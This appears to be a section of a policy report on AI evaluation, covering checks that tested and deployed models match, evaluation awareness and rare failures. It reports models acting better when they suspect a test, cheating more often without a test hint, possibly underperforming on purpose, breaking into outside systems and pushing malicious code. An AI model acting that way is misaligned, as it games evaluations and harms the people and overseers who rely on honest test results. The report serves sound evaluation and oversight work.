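Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run their full pollution controls only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and in 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported levels of up to 40 times the legal limit. An AI company could also give testers a better-behaved version of its system than the one it deploys, or the two could differ by accident because engineers updated one copy and forgot the other.

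| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version identifier and file fingerprint | The provider supplied the wrong model | Different filters, instructions or thresholds around the same model |
| Comparing outputs from the test and public endpoints | A changed or substituted model | Small differences, or special treatment of the authority's account |
| Covert purchase | Special treatment of known testers | Changes after the purchase |
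| Repeat test after an update | New faults, or old ones that have returned | Changes between tests |

An endpoint is the address to which software sends requests for a model. To compare the models behind two endpoints, evaluators have to collect many replies to the same questions from each and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance, because most models choose their words partly at random. The settings and safeguards must also match. Harmless questions are better for comparing a helpful-only version with the public one, because the two will answer harmful requests differently by design.

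*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measured how well such comparisons detect changes to a model. With about ten replies per question, the best method had a median power of 77%, so it would miss a typical change about a quarter of the time. The researchers then compared 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta published, and eleven gave significantly different outputs. Some of the companies may have compressed the model to save money, so a difference justifies asking questions but does not prove deceit.

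Detecting small differences in behaviour takes far more replies. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 2% of replies on the test endpoint and 4% on the public one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, evaluators need about 1,140 replies from each endpoint. With only 100 from each, they would usually miss it.

Evaluators can repeat the comparison through a covert account. They should mix their test questions with ordinary ones, reword any test questions the provider may have seen, and leave out their most valuable secret questions, because the provider will probably log everything they ask.

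The check confirms the match only for that day. An authority could agree a short test of a few hundred cases with its evaluator, run it after every update, and repeat the full test if the results change. It should also run the short test after a deployer changes a threshold.

### When a model suspects a test

A model can recognise that it may be under test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation.

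A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't matter if it would act the same way without it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness from consistent behavior and complains that Anthropic's report on the model gives little information about consistency. Anthropic did find that, in 43% of its audit transcripts, signs of awareness inside the model were connected to a specific choice. That figure isn't comparable with AISI's 96%, which counts all cases where the model considered that it might be in a test. Neither figure shows how the model would have behaved if it had suspected nothing.

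Evaluators can partly estimate how suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one unusual task, and peralice describes the results as tentative. The 34% may underestimate how often the model would cheat in real use, because it may have suspected a test even without the hint.

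The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested.

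If a model breaks into a test network, evaluators can conclude that it is able to do so, whether or not it identified the network as a test. Failure is less informative, because the model may have underperformed on purpose.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks it is in a simulation. They based this on a simulated recreation of AISI's July exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for that belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A company that dismisses a bad result because "the model knew it was a test" should have to show that the model had good reason to believe this and acts differently outside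 tests.

Good behaviour is the hardest result to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from real tasks. With white-box access, they can try to suppress the internal patterns linked to detecting a test and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. They can also compare test results with records of real use, where there are fewer signs of a test.

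### What remains hard to test

Even a large search can miss rare failures. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). These numbers don't give a failure rate, because the model probably had no internet connection in most of those runs. But a test of a few thousand ordinary runs would almost certainly have found none of the four. Evaluators are more likely to find rare failures if they work out which conditions make them likely and test those conditions many times.

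Evaluations end too soon to measure long-term effects. Privacy International found that the recruitment platforms scored generic AI-written CVs above human-written ones, even though the AI versions left out obvious information. As applicants learn this, more of them will probably use a chatbot, and the scores may become less useful to employers each year. Dispatchers who rely on a triage tool for years may lose some of their own skill. A deployer could track such changes by handling a small random share of cases without the tool, but the comparison would take years and the AI Act doesn't require it.

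Some harms depend more on how the deployer uses a system than on the system itself. One employer may use a hiring tool to rank applications and then read them all, while another rejects everyone below a cut-off score without reading their applications. A test at the vendor's office would give the same result for both. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says that deployers are often less powerful than developers and poorly placed to identify risks, so the company whose choices cause the harm may be the least able to test for it.

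Authorities can find these harms only by examining the tools' use across many employers. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027, and predicts that they will look closely at whether humans really review the decisions. They could start by asking each employer how often its recruiters overrule the tool and checking the answer against the logs.
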